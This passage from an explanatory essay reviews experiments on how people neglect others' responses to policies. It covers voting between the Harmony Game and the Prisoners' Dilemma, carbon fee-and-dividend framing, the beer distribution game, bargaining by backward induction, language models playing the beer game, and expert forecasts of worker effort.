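The tax increased cooperation in the control groups. In the last five rounds, their members cooperated 92 percent of the time in the Harmony Game and 16 percent in the Prisoners' Dilemma, and most of the difference appeared in the first round after the switch. In the Reverse Control groups, the figures were 93 and 30 percent. In the groups that voted, players earned an average of 7.74 points a round with the tax and 5.90 without it.

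Even so, 53.6 percent of the 528 voters chose the Prisoners' Dilemma in their first vote. Dal Bó and colleagues compare this figure with the 0 percent that theory predicts for rational voters, but it is also close to the 50 percent expected if everyone had tossed a coin. We can't tell from the count alone whether people voted for the worse game because they mispredicted its effects or because the tables confused them.

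In an earlier experiment, Pedro Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) found that 46 percent of participants preferred a Prisoners' Dilemma to a game that taxed only people who defected alone. But that game had two equilibria, only one of which was better than the Prisoners' Dilemma, so a voter could reasonably fear ending up in the other. That concern doesn't apply to the Harmony Game, in which each player has one best action whatever the other does.

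### Voters predicted half of the change

In three of the four versions with a vote, participants also predicted how likely a randomly chosen person in a similar session was to cooperate in each game. They made these predictions after voting but before learning which game had won, and they earned money for accuracy.

Voters who had started with the Prisoners' Dilemma expected the cooperation rate to be 35 percentage points higher in the Harmony Game, but the true difference in the control groups was 76. Those who had started with the Harmony Game expected a difference of 30 percentage points, when the true difference was 63. According to the formula above, the first group's average prediction implies that the tax would lower a voter's payoff by 0.9 points a round, while the true difference implies a gain of about 1.6 points, so the error was large enough to reverse the average voter's choice.

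Participants expected too little cooperation under the tax and too much without it, even when they had just played five rounds of the Prisoners' Dilemma and seen most people defect. But few expected the tax to have no effect on cooperation. Even those who voted for the Prisoners' Dilemma expected the tax to raise cooperation by about 20 points on average, which fits neither the level-k model nor analogy-based expectations.

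Some participants also seem to have overlooked that their own behavior would change in the new game. Dal Bó and colleagues inferred this from participants' votes, predictions and most recent choices, without asking about it directly. They estimated that about a third voted as if they would repeat their last action. This estimate is rough, because its standard error is 17 percentage points and the researchers worked out the precise assumptions behind it afterwards.

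People who expected others to change less were more likely to vote for the worse game, the Prisoners' Dilemma. Each additional 10 points of expected change was associated with a 5-percentage-point drop in the probability of voting for it. This is consistent with predictions driving votes, but participants stated their predictions after voting, so some may have chosen predictions that justified their votes.

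### Changing predictions at random

To find out whether predictions cause votes, the researchers ran an additional experiment with 192 students. It resembled the Random Dictator version, except that each participant faced a computer that cooperated as often as certain earlier groups had. The researchers also required every participant to defect in the Prisoners' Dilemma and cooperate in the Harmony Game, so voters had to predict only how often the computer would cooperate.

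Before voting, participants saw cooperation rates from some earlier groups. Half saw groups that had cooperated 50 percent of the time in both games. The other half saw groups that had cooperated 17 percent of the time in the Prisoners' Dilemma and 83 percent of the time in the Harmony Game. All the rates were true, and they differed because small groups vary by chance.

In the half that saw no difference, 76 percent voted for the Prisoners' Dilemma, compared with slightly less than 42 percent in the other half. Because the researchers had assigned the figures at random, this 34-point difference is strong evidence that people vote based on what they expect others to do.

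The 76 percent vote for the Prisoners' Dilemma is not in itself a measure of neglect, because someone who took two rates of 50 percent at face value would correctly calculate that this game paid 3 points more. The 42 percent vote is harder to justify, since the figures those voters saw favoured the Harmony Game by about 1 point. They seem to have only partly believed the figures, because on average they predicted a difference of 36 percentage points between the rates after seeing one of 66.

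The size of the effect of expectations on votes is less certain. The information moved the average prediction by only 16 points and accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in predictions. Economists would measure the strength of the information's effect on predictions with an F-statistic and usually want it to be at least 10, but here it was about 8. Using a method that allows for this weakness, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that one extra point of expected change reduces votes for the worse game by between 1.2 and 7 percentage points. Their best estimate is 2.2, more than four times the figure from the simple correlation. They think that errors in measuring predictions may explain part of the gap. The drop from 76 to 42 percent does not depend on these calculations.

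Together, the experiments come close to meeting all three conditions for neglect. Voters could have worked out the response from two small tables, which they could view on their screens for as long as they liked. On average they predicted about half of it, and when the researchers changed voters' predictions, the votes changed too.

### What repeated voting changed

In the Majority Repeated version, participants voted again before each of the last five rounds. Support for the Prisoners' Dilemma fell from 51 percent in the first vote to 28 percent in the fifth. The share of people who had to play it fell faster, from 45 to 10 percent, because a minority of mistaken voters rarely wins a majority vote.

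Experience with the Harmony Game did not convince everyone to prefer it. By the fifth vote, nearly three-quarters of those who still preferred the Prisoners' Dilemma had played the Harmony Game. Of that group, 72 percent had seen cooperation differ by more than 50 points between the games, which should have been enough to change their minds.

This setting favours learning because each round took little time, participants could reverse a bad choice in the next vote, and they saw the consequences at once. A government, by contrast, may wait years to see the effects of a reform it adopts, and it never sees the effects of one it rejects.

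### Cognitive ability and the burden of a tax

A voter can oppose the tax because she does not understand it, or because she understands it but thinks others will not. Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2024) studied both possibilities and also found that a majority supported an inefficient status quo, according to *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026). Support for the better rule rose with voters' cognitive ability and with their confidence that other citizens could understand the reform and adjust to it.

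The second result complicates the idea that voters simply forget about other people. A voter may think carefully about how her fellow citizens will respond and conclude that they won't see that cooperation is now in their interest. She would be wrong, given how quickly players in the control groups adjusted. But explaining the tax to her would not help, because she would need evidence about the others, such as the figures in the information experiment.

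Dal Bó and colleagues found no such link with ability. Neither scores on the SAT, the American university admission test, nor performance in a number-guessing game like Nagel's predicted how their participants voted. This may be because their participants were so alike. The average mathematics score they reported was 724 out of 800, which leaves little room for differences in ability to show up. Dal Bó and colleagues also suggest that guessing what others are doing at the same moment may be a different skill from thinking about what they will do at a later stage.

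Voters can also overlook how sellers respond to a tax. Suppose that buyers can choose between a tax of 3 euros on themselves and a tax of 4 euros on sellers. If sellers pass on the whole tax by raising their prices, buyers pay either way and should choose the smaller tax. Sausgruber and Tyran created a market like this in experiments published in 2005 and 2011, and buyers preferred the larger tax on sellers. In the earlier experiment, they also asked participants how taxes would affect prices, and most did not understand the effect.

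Dal Bó and colleagues argue that buyers may have disliked the idea of paying a tax themselves, regardless of its effect on prices. They also note that Sausgruber and Tyran did not examine whether the people with the worst predictions were the ones who voted for the larger tax. Sausgruber and Tyran's results are consistent with neglect, but only the prediction error is well established.

### Discounting a share of the revenue

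In the Harmony Game the tax revenue disappears. Many carbon tax proposals would instead return it in equal payments to every resident, which supporters call *fee and dividend*. People who cause less pollution than average would then receive more than they pay. These proposals are often unpopular even with those who would gain. Vora's *Policy Blind Spots*, citing work by Douenne and Fabre, reports that about 70 percent of households in France would benefit directly from such a policy, but only 14 percent thought they would, and support was about 10 percent.

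Vora suspected that people have trouble valuing their share of the revenue and tested this with 56 participants in a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each round, the participant belonged to an imaginary economy with 1,000 robots. Everyone could buy up to four objects and resell them at known values. A computer made all purchases in the buyer's best interest. The participant decided only whether to accept or reject a "feature", which was in effect a tax with an equal dividend or a subsidy with an equal charge to pay for it. In some rounds, she instead decided whether to remove an existing feature. She then stated how much her choice was worth to her.

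In one round, objects cost 55 and the participant could resell her best one for only 50, so she would buy nothing with or without a tax. Each robot would buy two objects even after a tax of 20. The tax would therefore cost her nothing and bring her a dividend of 40. In another round, a subsidy of 20 would save her 20 on the one object she wanted, but every robot would buy four subsidised objects, and her share of the subsidy bill would be 80.

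Participants made the wrong choice 26 percent of the time. The error rate was 40 percent when their share of the revenue or the bill mattered more than the effect on their own purchases, and 21 percent when it mattered less. From the stated values, Vora estimated the weight that participants gave to each part of a policy's effect, where 1 is correct:

| What the participant had to value | Weight |
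|---|---|
| Change in what she pays, if she buys the same objects as before | 1.05 |
| Gain from adjusting her own purchases | 0.78 |
| Her share of the revenue or bill, if others buy the same objects as before | 0.41 |
| Change in that share because others adjust their purchases | −0.01 |

Participants also gave losses about 23 percent extra weight. After separating all these effects, Vora found no reliable sign of a general dislike of policies or a preference for the status quo.

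Vora concludes that the main problem is neglect of *distributed effects*, which reach a person through the distribution of the revenue, and that failure to foresee adjustment is secondary. Dal Bó and colleagues give a different diagnosis. The share of revenue a person would receive if nobody changed their purchases is a direct effect, because it doesn't depend on anyone adjusting to the tax. Participants gave this share less than half its proper weight, so people can misjudge a policy badly without neglecting any indirect effect.

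But the two diagnoses conflict less than they seem to. The adjustment that Vora describes as secondary is mostly the change in the participant's own purchases, which corresponds to the +1 in the Harmony Game. The closest match to the +6 is the last row of the table, where participants gave other people's adjustment no weight. Combining the two discounts in the rows above would have given it a weight of about 0.32. Neglect of revenue also can't explain the votes against the Harmony Game, which returns no revenue. Both experiments fit a broader explanation, that people undervalue whatever reaches them through other people's choices, and do so most when those choices are about to change.

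### Two descriptions of the same carbon policy

If the dividend confuses people, they should find a policy without one easier to judge. Vora designed an alternative called *penalty and reward*, in which people pay only for emissions above the national average and receive a reward for staying below it.

Suppose the rate is $100 a ton and the average person emits 10 tons a year. Under fee and dividend, someone who emits 6 tons pays $600 and receives $1,000, so she gains $400. Under penalty and reward, she receives $400 for being 4 tons below the average. Someone who emits 15 tons loses $500 under either policy. In general, a person with emissions *q* gains τ(*q̄* − *q*) under both policies, where τ is the rate and *q̄* is the average.

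Vora described both policies to American adults in an online survey in the summer of 2023. In the main comparison, about 250 people rated each policy on a scale from −100 to 100. Fee and dividend was supported by 48 percent and penalty and reward by 83 percent, with support defined as a rating of at least 5. The average ratings were 49 points apart. When Vora showed a separate sample one policy at a time, so that nobody could compare them, the gap was still 38 points.

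Participants also completed 15 rounds of the abstract task from the laboratory. The gap between the two policies was 33 points larger among those who discounted distributed effects more than the median participant than among the rest, which links the survey to the laboratory mistake. Explaining the original policy better had much less effect. When Vora gave two small groups an extra sentence about who would gain and lose, support for fee and dividend rose by at most 3 percentage points.

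Experience with a rule may win people's support better than explanation does, as it did in the repeated votes on the Harmony Game. Vora notes that most people in British Columbia opposed the carbon tax before it began, but a majority supported it three years later.

### Reforms that attract pessimistic voters

Vora's policy removes a step that voters find difficult. Ghidoni and colleagues looked for a reform that voters would support even if they kept making the same mistake. They proposed *priority policies*. When one player cooperates and the other defects, these policies give the cooperator a prize and charge the defector a penalty. If everyone cooperates, nobody pays the penalty or collects the prize.

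Some countries already allocate donated organs in a similar way, by moving registered donors up the waiting list. A citizen who doubts that others will register has more reason to register herself, because she would then be ahead of most people. If everyone reasons like this, the advantage disappears, but more organs become available.

The researchers tested the idea in Valencia, with 1,104 participants across all versions of the experiment. People played the same Prisoners' Dilemma as in the American experiment for five rounds and then voted on a reform, which differed from group to group. One group voted on the original tax. Another voted on the tax combined with a prize and penalty of 5 points:

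| Tax with priority | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 8, 8 | 7, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 7 | 1, 1 |

A further group voted on a prize and penalty of 8 points without any tax:

| Priority alone | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 9, 9 | 11, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 11 | 5, 5 |

Under all these reforms, a player does best by cooperating whatever the other player does, and most participants cooperated. Before participants had tried the reform, support was 27.5 percent for the tax, 41.7 percent for the tax with priority, and 70 percent for priority alone.

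The split that Dal Bó and colleagues devised helps to explain these numbers. We can apply it to each reform by starting again from two defectors who earn 5 points each:

| Reform | Direct effect | Own adjustment | Others' adjustment | Total gain | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | −4 | +1 | +6 | +3 | 27.5% |
| Tax with priority | −4 | +6 | +1 | +3 | 41.7% |
| Priority alone | 0 | +6 | −2 | +4 | 70% |

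Adding the prize to the tax leaves the total gain at 3 points, but most of the benefit now comes from the voter's own change in behavior rather than other people's. A pessimist who expects to be the only one cooperating compares the 5 points she earns now with 2 under the tax, 7 under the tax with priority, and 11 under priority alone.

Ghidoni and colleagues found that most people still rejected the tax with priority because they were too optimistic about the status quo. Of those who voted against this reform, 93 percent overestimated how often others would cooperate without it. Suppose a voter expects 40 percent of people to cooperate in either game. She then expects to earn 7.4 points whether she defects in the Prisoners' Dilemma or cooperates under the tax with priority. If she expects more cooperation than that, she will vote against the reform. She would still favor priority alone if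 she expected fewer than 75 percent to cooperate.

Voters' predictions about others mattered less under priority alone than under the plain tax. Under the plain tax, support for the status quo was about 9 percentage points lower for each additional 10 points of cooperation that voters expected after the reform. Under priority alone, there was no reliable relationship. To check how many people had failed to foresee their own adjustment, the researchers raised the payoff for mutual defection under the tax with priority from 1 to 5, so that a voter who expected nothing to change would lose nothing. Opposition fell from 58 to 51 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

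Several differences could explain the rise from 41.7 to 70 percent. Priority alone has a larger prize, no tax, and a gain of 4 points instead of 3. Ghidoni and colleagues interpret the increase as the effect of the whole package. The rise from 27.5 to 41.7 percent is a cleaner test of the prize, because the tax and the total gain stayed the same.

Priority policies do not stop voters from neglecting how other people will respond. A voter who expects to cooperate alone under the last reform expects 11 points and gets 9, which is still more than the 5 she had. The remedy also needs a designer who already knows how people will respond and can choose the payoffs accordingly. A designer could use the same principle to win votes for a harmful rule, because a voter who neglects other people's responses will accept any rule that gives her a high payoff for moving first. Half the American voters who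 started under the tax voted to abolish it, and a lone defector in the Prisoners' Dilemma would have earned 11 points.

### Aversion to taxes, students and stakes

A dislike of taxes does not seem to fully explain the votes. Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge survey evidence that people try harder to avoid a cost when it is called a tax, but their instructions used the word only once before the vote. People who started with the Harmony Game read about a subsidy instead, and half of them still voted for the Prisoners' Dilemma. In the information experiment, both groups read the same description of the tax but voted very differently. In Valencia, Ghidoni and colleagues avoided the words "tax", "prize" and "punishment", and 72.5 percent of voters still rejected the tax. Vora adds that participants often accepted harmful subsidies, which an aversion to taxes would not explain.

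Framing is a more serious problem for the carbon survey, because its two policies differed in name and description. "Reward" is an attractive word, and some respondents may have liked the idea of penalising heavy polluters. More respondents thought their own emissions were below average than above it, so they could easily imagine that others would pay. Vora responds that the gap was largest among people who had made the mistake in the abstract task, which had nothing to do with pollution. This is good evidence that the mistake contributed to the gap. But Vora's measures of faulty reasoning, together with the order of the survey and the extra sentences, explain only about 7 percent of the variation in the gap between individuals, so much of the variation could have other causes.

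Other explanations fit the results less well. If voters had preferred the familiar, those who played the Harmony Game first should have supported it overwhelmingly. Concern for the other player cannot explain votes in the information experiment, where the other player was a computer. Risk aversion would raise the change in cooperation that a voter needs to expect, but from 50 points to about 61 at most, and the actual change was 76 points.

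Most of the laboratory participants were students, who may not vote as other people do. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that this makes their results conservative, because students at elite universities should find two small tables easier to understand than most citizens find a real policy. Later results are consistent with this. The plain tax won less support in Valencia, where most participants attended a large public university, than in the comparable American version, where 47 percent supported it. Ghidoni and colleagues consider the difference in participants a plausible reason, though they had also changed the instructions slightly. Vora's laboratory participants chose correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the wider public in the survey, who played a shorter set of rounds.

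Unlike the participants, citizens can get help from politicians and journalists, who might explain how people will respond to a reform. Dal Bó and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because politicians often gain more by agreeing with voters than by correcting them, and commercial media have a similar incentive.

The stakes were also small. Each participant stood to gain about $3 from playing five rounds of the Harmony Game instead of the Prisoners' Dilemma, which might not justify much thought. But Vora points out that citizens have little incentive to study policies either. A single vote almost never decides a national election, whereas each participant in the Random Dictator version had a one-in-six chance of choosing the rule for the whole group. In this respect, these participants probably had more reason to think about their choice than voters in a national election do.

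That answer does not carry over to a manager, a minister or an AI developer, who may choose a rule alone and lose a great deal if it fails. None of these researchers raised the payments to test whether people would then predict better. They also did not let voters consult a colleague or try the new rule on a small group first, as a designer with a budget could.

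## Experiments with delayed and indirect effects

Voters in the Harmony Game saw the effects of a rule in the next round, but many designers have to act again before the effects of their last decision appear. Researchers have studied this problem with two kinds of task. Participants have to either keep track of the delayed effects of their own decisions or work out how someone else will respond several moves later.

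### The beer distribution game

The best-known task with delays is the beer distribution game, a teaching exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Four players manage a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each player receives beer from the supplier above, ships it to the customer below, and decides how much to order. An order takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Only the factory faces a fixed delay, because it can brew as much as it likes. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case of unfilled orders costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but its members may not talk, and only the retailer sees how much the public buys.

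The public buys 4 cases a week at first and 8 a week from week 5 onwards. Nothing else disturbs the system.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; journal article 1989), Sterman analysed 11 games played by a total of 44 MIT students and business executives. He had collected 48 games but dropped those with serious bookkeeping errors. Games with the highest costs were slightly more prone to such errors, so the remaining players were probably a little better than average.

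Orders grew at every step up the chain. Peak orders averaged 15 cases a week for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories, although consumers never bought more than 8. This growth in order swings up the chain is known as the *bullwhip effect*. Players typically ran out of beer, built up a backlog, and then received far more than they could sell.

The average team spent $2,028, about ten times Sterman's benchmark of $204. He considered the true optimum too complex to calculate, so he set the benchmark by simulating the game with a simple ordering rule and searching for the settings that gave the lowest cost. The simulated players had no more information than the real ones, but he chose their settings by testing them against the actual demand, so part of the gap reflects hindsight. The players' ordering habits are better evidence of a mistake than their costs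 are.

### Ordering the same beer three times

Sterman fitted this rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (S′ − stock − β × pending orders)

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. "Stock" is the beer on hand minus any backlog, and "pending orders" are orders placed but not yet received. S′ is a target, and α is the share of any shortfall that the player orders each week. β is the weight she gives pending orders. If β is 1, she counts a case on order as much as a case on the shelf, and if it is 0, she ignores an order until it arrives, like a diner in Sterman's example who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because she is still hungry.

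In a simplified example, a shopkeeper sells 4 cases a week, likes to have 12 in stock, and normally has 8 on order. An order placed in week 1 arrives in week 4. In week 1 a customer unexpectedly buys 12 extra cases and empties the shop, and then sales return to 4 a week. The shopkeeper wants to make up any shortfall at once, so α is 1.

| Week | Stock, ignoring pending orders | Order | Stock, counting pending orders | Order |
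|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

In week 1 the shopkeeper orders 16 cases whether or not she counts pending orders, 4 to replace normal sales and 12 to fill the gap. In week 2 the shelf is still empty. If she ignores pending orders, her target is 12 and she orders 4 + (12 − 0) = 16 again. If she counts them, her target is 20, which includes the 8 cases normally on order. She already has 20 on order, so she needs only 4 + (20 − 0 − 20) = 4.

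The forgetful shopkeeper's customers have bought exactly 4 cases a week since week 2, but she orders the missing 12 cases three times and ends up with three times the stock she wants. She then orders nothing until week 13, too late to stop her stock from falling to 4 cases, so she starts ordering too much again.

The average weight among Sterman's players was 0.34, and only five of them had a weight above two-thirds. With a weight of 0.34, the shopkeeper would order about 16, 12 and 9 cases in the first three weeks, and her stock would reach 25. Sterman's players ordered only about a quarter of any shortfall each week, which is more cautious than the shopkeeper and dampens the swings. In his benchmark, both this fraction (α) and the weight (β) are 1, since someone who keeps track of what is on the way can safely correct a shortage all at once.

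Two factory players show the difference in the actual game. The factory player on team Grizzly had a β of 0 and an α of 0.65. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, this player's orders rose to 50. The factory later held 69 cases while the distributor was ordering about 5 a week. The factory player on team Suds had a β of 1.05 and faced a distributor who ordered as many as 50 cases. This player's orders rose by less than the distributor's, which helped stabilize the supply chain.

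### Other explanations for the low weight

The factory players' beer always arrived on time, so they, unlike other players, had no reason to discount pending orders out of doubt that a supplier could fill them. Yet in Sterman's table of estimates, the ten factory players whose weight on these orders could be measured average about 0.25, lower than the figure for all players.

Time pressure and uncertainty about teammates also seem insufficient as explanations. In Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), participants playing alone, with complete information and no time limit, made investment decisions for a simulated economy. They still failed to allow for investments they had already ordered, and their decisions produced large cycles in the economy.

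Most of the excess cost came from the players' ordering habits rather than from erratic decisions. When Sterman replaced the players with rules fitted to their orders, which applied the same habits consistently every week, costs fell by only about 5 percent.

After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell steeply. Many were shocked by the real figures, and some refused to believe them. The players had blamed customers for swings that the team had created, so they thought better demand forecasts would have helped. As Sterman points out, even a perfect forecast would not stop someone who ignores pending orders from ordering too much.

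Sterman calls such errors *misperceptions of feedback*, a term that covers neglect of both delayed and indirect effects. The arrival of beer already on order is a direct but delayed effect. The swings in other players' orders are partly an indirect effect, because a large order can empty the supplier's stock, lengthen the wait, and prompt further orders up the chain. The weight β measures only the neglect of delay. The sketches suggest that players missed the indirect effect as well, though Sterman collected them after the game, when players had a reason to blame someone else.

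### Looking ahead in a bargaining game

A player's orders show what she did but not what she thought about. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) came closer to observing thought by recording where people looked for information. Participants bargained in pairs over a sum of money for up to three rounds. If the responder rejected an offer, the pair moved to the next round, with less money to divide.

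The standard solution is *backward induction*, working from the last round back to the first. Suppose players A and B take turns proposing how to split a sum that is $5 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third, with A proposing first. In the third round, A can keep practically all of the $1.25, since B would get nothing by refusing. In the second round, B therefore has to offer A $1.25 and keeps the other $1.25. In the first round, A has to offer B only $1.25 and can keep $3.75. The equilibrium offer in the experiment was also $1.25, while an equal split would have been $2.50.

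The average offer was $2.11. A proposer might offer that much because she has not thought about the later rounds, because she wants to be fair, or because she expects people to reject a low offer. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers had some participants bargain with computer players, which the participants knew would follow the equilibrium strategy. Proposers had little reason to be generous to a computer and no reason to expect it to reject $1.25 out of spite. The researchers also taught some participants backward induction.

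| Situation | Average offer |
|---|---|
| To another person | $2.11 |
| To a robot | $1.84 |
| To a robot, after instruction | $1.22 |
| Equilibrium | $1.25 |

Offers to people were 86 cents above the equilibrium. Replacing the human opponent with a robot reduced this excess by 27 cents, which is the most that we can attribute to fairness or to fear of a human's rejection. The remaining 59 cents disappeared after instruction. Johnson and colleagues note that theories in which people dislike inequality or return kindness cannot explain the 59 cents, because they predict equilibrium offers to robots.

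The instruction might also have worked by hinting that a low offer was the expected answer, but records of where participants looked make this less likely to be the full explanation. A computer display logged which sums they looked at, in what order and for how long. Without instruction, participants looked ahead only to a limited extent, roughly as Jehiel's limited-horizon model assumes. The order in which they looked at the sums for different rounds, and the time they spent on them, did not fit backward induction. After instruction, their search did fit it.

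Teaching only one side to reason backwards had a smaller effect. When trained participants bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. The equilibrium offer is best for a trained proposer only if the responder will accept it, and an untrained responder might not.

### Experience, stakes and shared information

Johnson and colleagues found that people learn backward induction quickly from a teacher. Learning it from experience seems harder, at least when effects are delayed. Voters in the Harmony Game improved with practice, but in the beer game a glut arrives weeks after the orders that caused it. Downstream demand has often fallen by then, and players blame that fall for the glut.

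Business experience does not seem to solve this. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which students and experienced managers got comparable results in the beer game. Experience with looking ahead may be more useful. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) found that many expert chess players reasoned backwards correctly in a "race" game, a contest with one winner. Race games test this ability cleanly because the winning strategy works whatever the opponent does. Chess players also practise looking ahead for years and soon find out when they have misjudged a position, whereas few managers get such clear feedback.

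Large rewards do not guarantee foresight either. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*, where contestants play for valuable prizes in a game they could solve by backward induction. Some contestants failed to do so, even with far more at stake than the few dollars available in most laboratories.

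A more promising remedy is to give people better information. In 2006 Croson and Donohue let some beer-game teams see the inventories along the whole chain, which reduced the swings in orders without eliminating them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports that a large replication project published in 2023 repeated this experiment and other well-known studies, and that the results agreed with the original findings across research teams and locations. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the shared figure is each player's stock plus the beer on order, so it includes the pending orders that Sterman's players underweighted. That could be part of why sharing works, though the comparison does not separate the effect of seeing one's own pending orders from the effect of seeing everyone else's stock.

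### Language models as players

Researchers can make language models play the same game many times under identical conditions, which is impossible with people because they remember earlier games. Long and colleagues put copies of a model in all four roles and ran a 25-week game 30 times for each of three models. Demand again rose from 4 cases to 8. Without special preparation, teams running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini spent 33 percent less on average than teams of American students, and teams running the small open model Qwen-3 4B spent 77 percent less.

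Costs varied widely between runs. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. In a further test, customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the team had no outside reason to change its orders. Orders still varied from run to run. The variation was slight for the retailer but larger for players higher up the supply chain and later in the game. Long and colleagues call this amplification of the models' own inconsistency *agent bullwhip*.

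They tried to stabilise the orders by asking the model 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer, but this did not help. They conclude that the models have systematic faults, such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer on order. This is plausible but less certain than Sterman's diagnosis of human players, because the game can amplify any small variation left in the most common answers, and the test does not show which mistake a model is making.

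Training on simulated games worked much better. Long and colleagues scored each order by its player's costs from that week to the end of the game, so an order that caused a glut later counted against the model. The average cost for Qwen-3 4B fell from 1,585 to 952, and its worst result fell from 2,847 to 1,353. This version trained one model on the experience of all four roles. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, orders became only slightly steadier and extreme orders still occurred. The models may have needed experience of the whole chain to learn how one role's orders affect the other roles.

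Information that helps people does not necessarily help models. Telling each model what the public was buying reduced costs, but telling it about inventories or beer on order helped little and often made the swings worse. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 older models, and most did not order more steadily when they could see the whole team's inventory positions.

The comparisons between models are sounder than the comparison with people. Each model played the same game 30 times, whereas the student results came from classes over three years. The beer game is a standard teaching exercise, so descriptions of it may have been in the models' training data. Long and colleagues tested mostly small models, and more capable ones could do better.

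### From placing orders to setting rules

In these experiments, beer-game players chose quantities and bargainers made offers under rules that the researchers had fixed. No participant set a rule for others to follow, so the results apply only when designers face the same kind of problem as the participants.

One such case is a designer who keeps adjusting a rule while waiting for it to work. Sterman lists the American central bank's control of the money supply as a problem with the same structure as managing an inventory. Suppose a sales bonus takes three months to change behaviour. A manager who raises it every month because sales have not moved yet makes the same mistake as a player who orders the same beer three times because it has not arrived, and she may later blame the market for the result. The beer game gives us reason to expect this mistake, but not to assume that it is as common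 among managers who have records, colleagues and more than a minute or two for each decision.

Sterman suspected that problems arise in real markets because firms cannot see what their competitors have under way, not because managers forget what they have ordered. In commercial construction, for example, several developers may respond to the same shortage of offices. Similarly, two government departments could both tighten rules on the same industry. If neither could have known about the other's plans, their mistake does not meet the first condition for neglect, that the effect was foreseeable.

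The bargaining experiment is closer to the designer's position, because an offer's success depends on another person's response. It also nearly meets all three conditions for neglect. The sums were available on the screen, untaught participants did not examine them in the way needed to predict a robot's response, and those who learned to do so made different offers. But the game had three rounds, known sums and two possible answers to each offer. Before the manager of a help desk can use backward induction, she has to realise that her staff could cut calls short.

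## Can people predict how others will respond to incentives?

A designer choosing between a bonus, a fine and thanks must guess how agents will respond to each. In the voting experiments, people foresaw about half of the change in others' behaviour, but those agents had only two actions to choose from. Researchers have also collected predictions about pay, praise and other motives, and compared them with what the agents did or said about themselves. People underestimated some responses and overestimated others.

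### Forecasts by 208 academics

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort*, offered people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, $1 each to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, with a point for every a-b pair. Each of the 9,861 workers in the final sample faced one of 18 randomly assigned schemes, which differed mainly in one paragraph of the instructions. Workers offered no further reward averaged 1,521 points. A bonus of 1 cent per 100 points raised the average to 2,029, and 10 cents per 100 points raised it to 2,175.

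DellaVigna and Pope gave these three averages to 208 academics, mainly economists and psychologists who study behaviour, and asked them to forecast the other 15. They promised to pay five randomly chosen academics from this group up to $1,000 each, depending on the accuracy of their forecasts.

| Scheme | Average score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gift of 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 | 1,709 |
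| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | Over 200 points too low |
| 1 cent to the Red Cross per 100 points | 1,907 | 1,894 |
| 50% chance of 2 cents per 100 points | 1,977 | 1,941 |
| Bonus of 40 or 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | About 2,150 | About 2,000 |

Most of these errors are small. The average forecast correctly ranked all six schemes that offered workers no performance pay of their own: the gift, two donations to the Red Cross that grew with the score, and three messages, such as a remark that many earlier participants had scored more than 2,000.

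The experts' forecasts were least accurate for the smallest payment, 1 cent per 1,000 points. On average, they expected it to produce about 12 percent less effort than the money alone would justify, and about 35 percent of them expected it to produce a lower score than no payment. The 1-cent payment actually raised the score by 24 percent.

A simple model did better. In it, the worker chooses the number of points *e* that maximises

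(*s* + *p*)·*e* − *c*(*e*)

where *p* is the pay per point, *c*(*e*) is the cost of the effort, and *s* is whatever else makes a point worth scoring, such as a sense of duty. DellaVigna and Pope estimated the unknown parts from the same three averages that the experts saw. Raising pay tenfold, from 1 cent to 10, had increased effort by only about 7 percent, and the model implied that cutting it tenfold would reduce effort by about as much. It predicted 1,893 points for the tiny payment, 10 more than the workers scored. The experts therefore had figures from which they could have worked out the answer, but many seem to have believed that such a small payment would offend people and lower *s*.

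They had some reason to believe this. DellaVigna and Pope found six earlier studies of very low pay, with mixed results. The average effect was close to zero, but it became clearly negative when widely cited studies got more weight, so an expert who relied on the best-known results would have expected harm. Even so, for the eight comparisons that earlier studies covered, predictions based on those studies missed by more than twice as much as the experts' predictions did.

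A quarter of the experts also underrated ordinary pay. They expected that telling workers about other people's scores, or promising to show them how they compared, would beat a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points. Neither beat even a bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points.

Few designers get as much help as these experts had. They knew how workers had responded to three similar schemes, and errors in opposite directions cancelled out when DellaVigna and Pope averaged their forecasts. They also did not have to predict cheating. The instructions banned programs that press the keys automatically, and a pilot had suggested that nobody could physically exceed 3,500 points, but 48 workers scored more than 4,000. DellaVigna and Pope excluded them as probable users of such programs. That was sensible for a study of effort, but a designer who pays by the keystroke has to expect such programs. The experts' success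 shows that people can forecast how hard others will work under a scheme, but not whether they can foresee how others will game it.

### The belief that other people work for money

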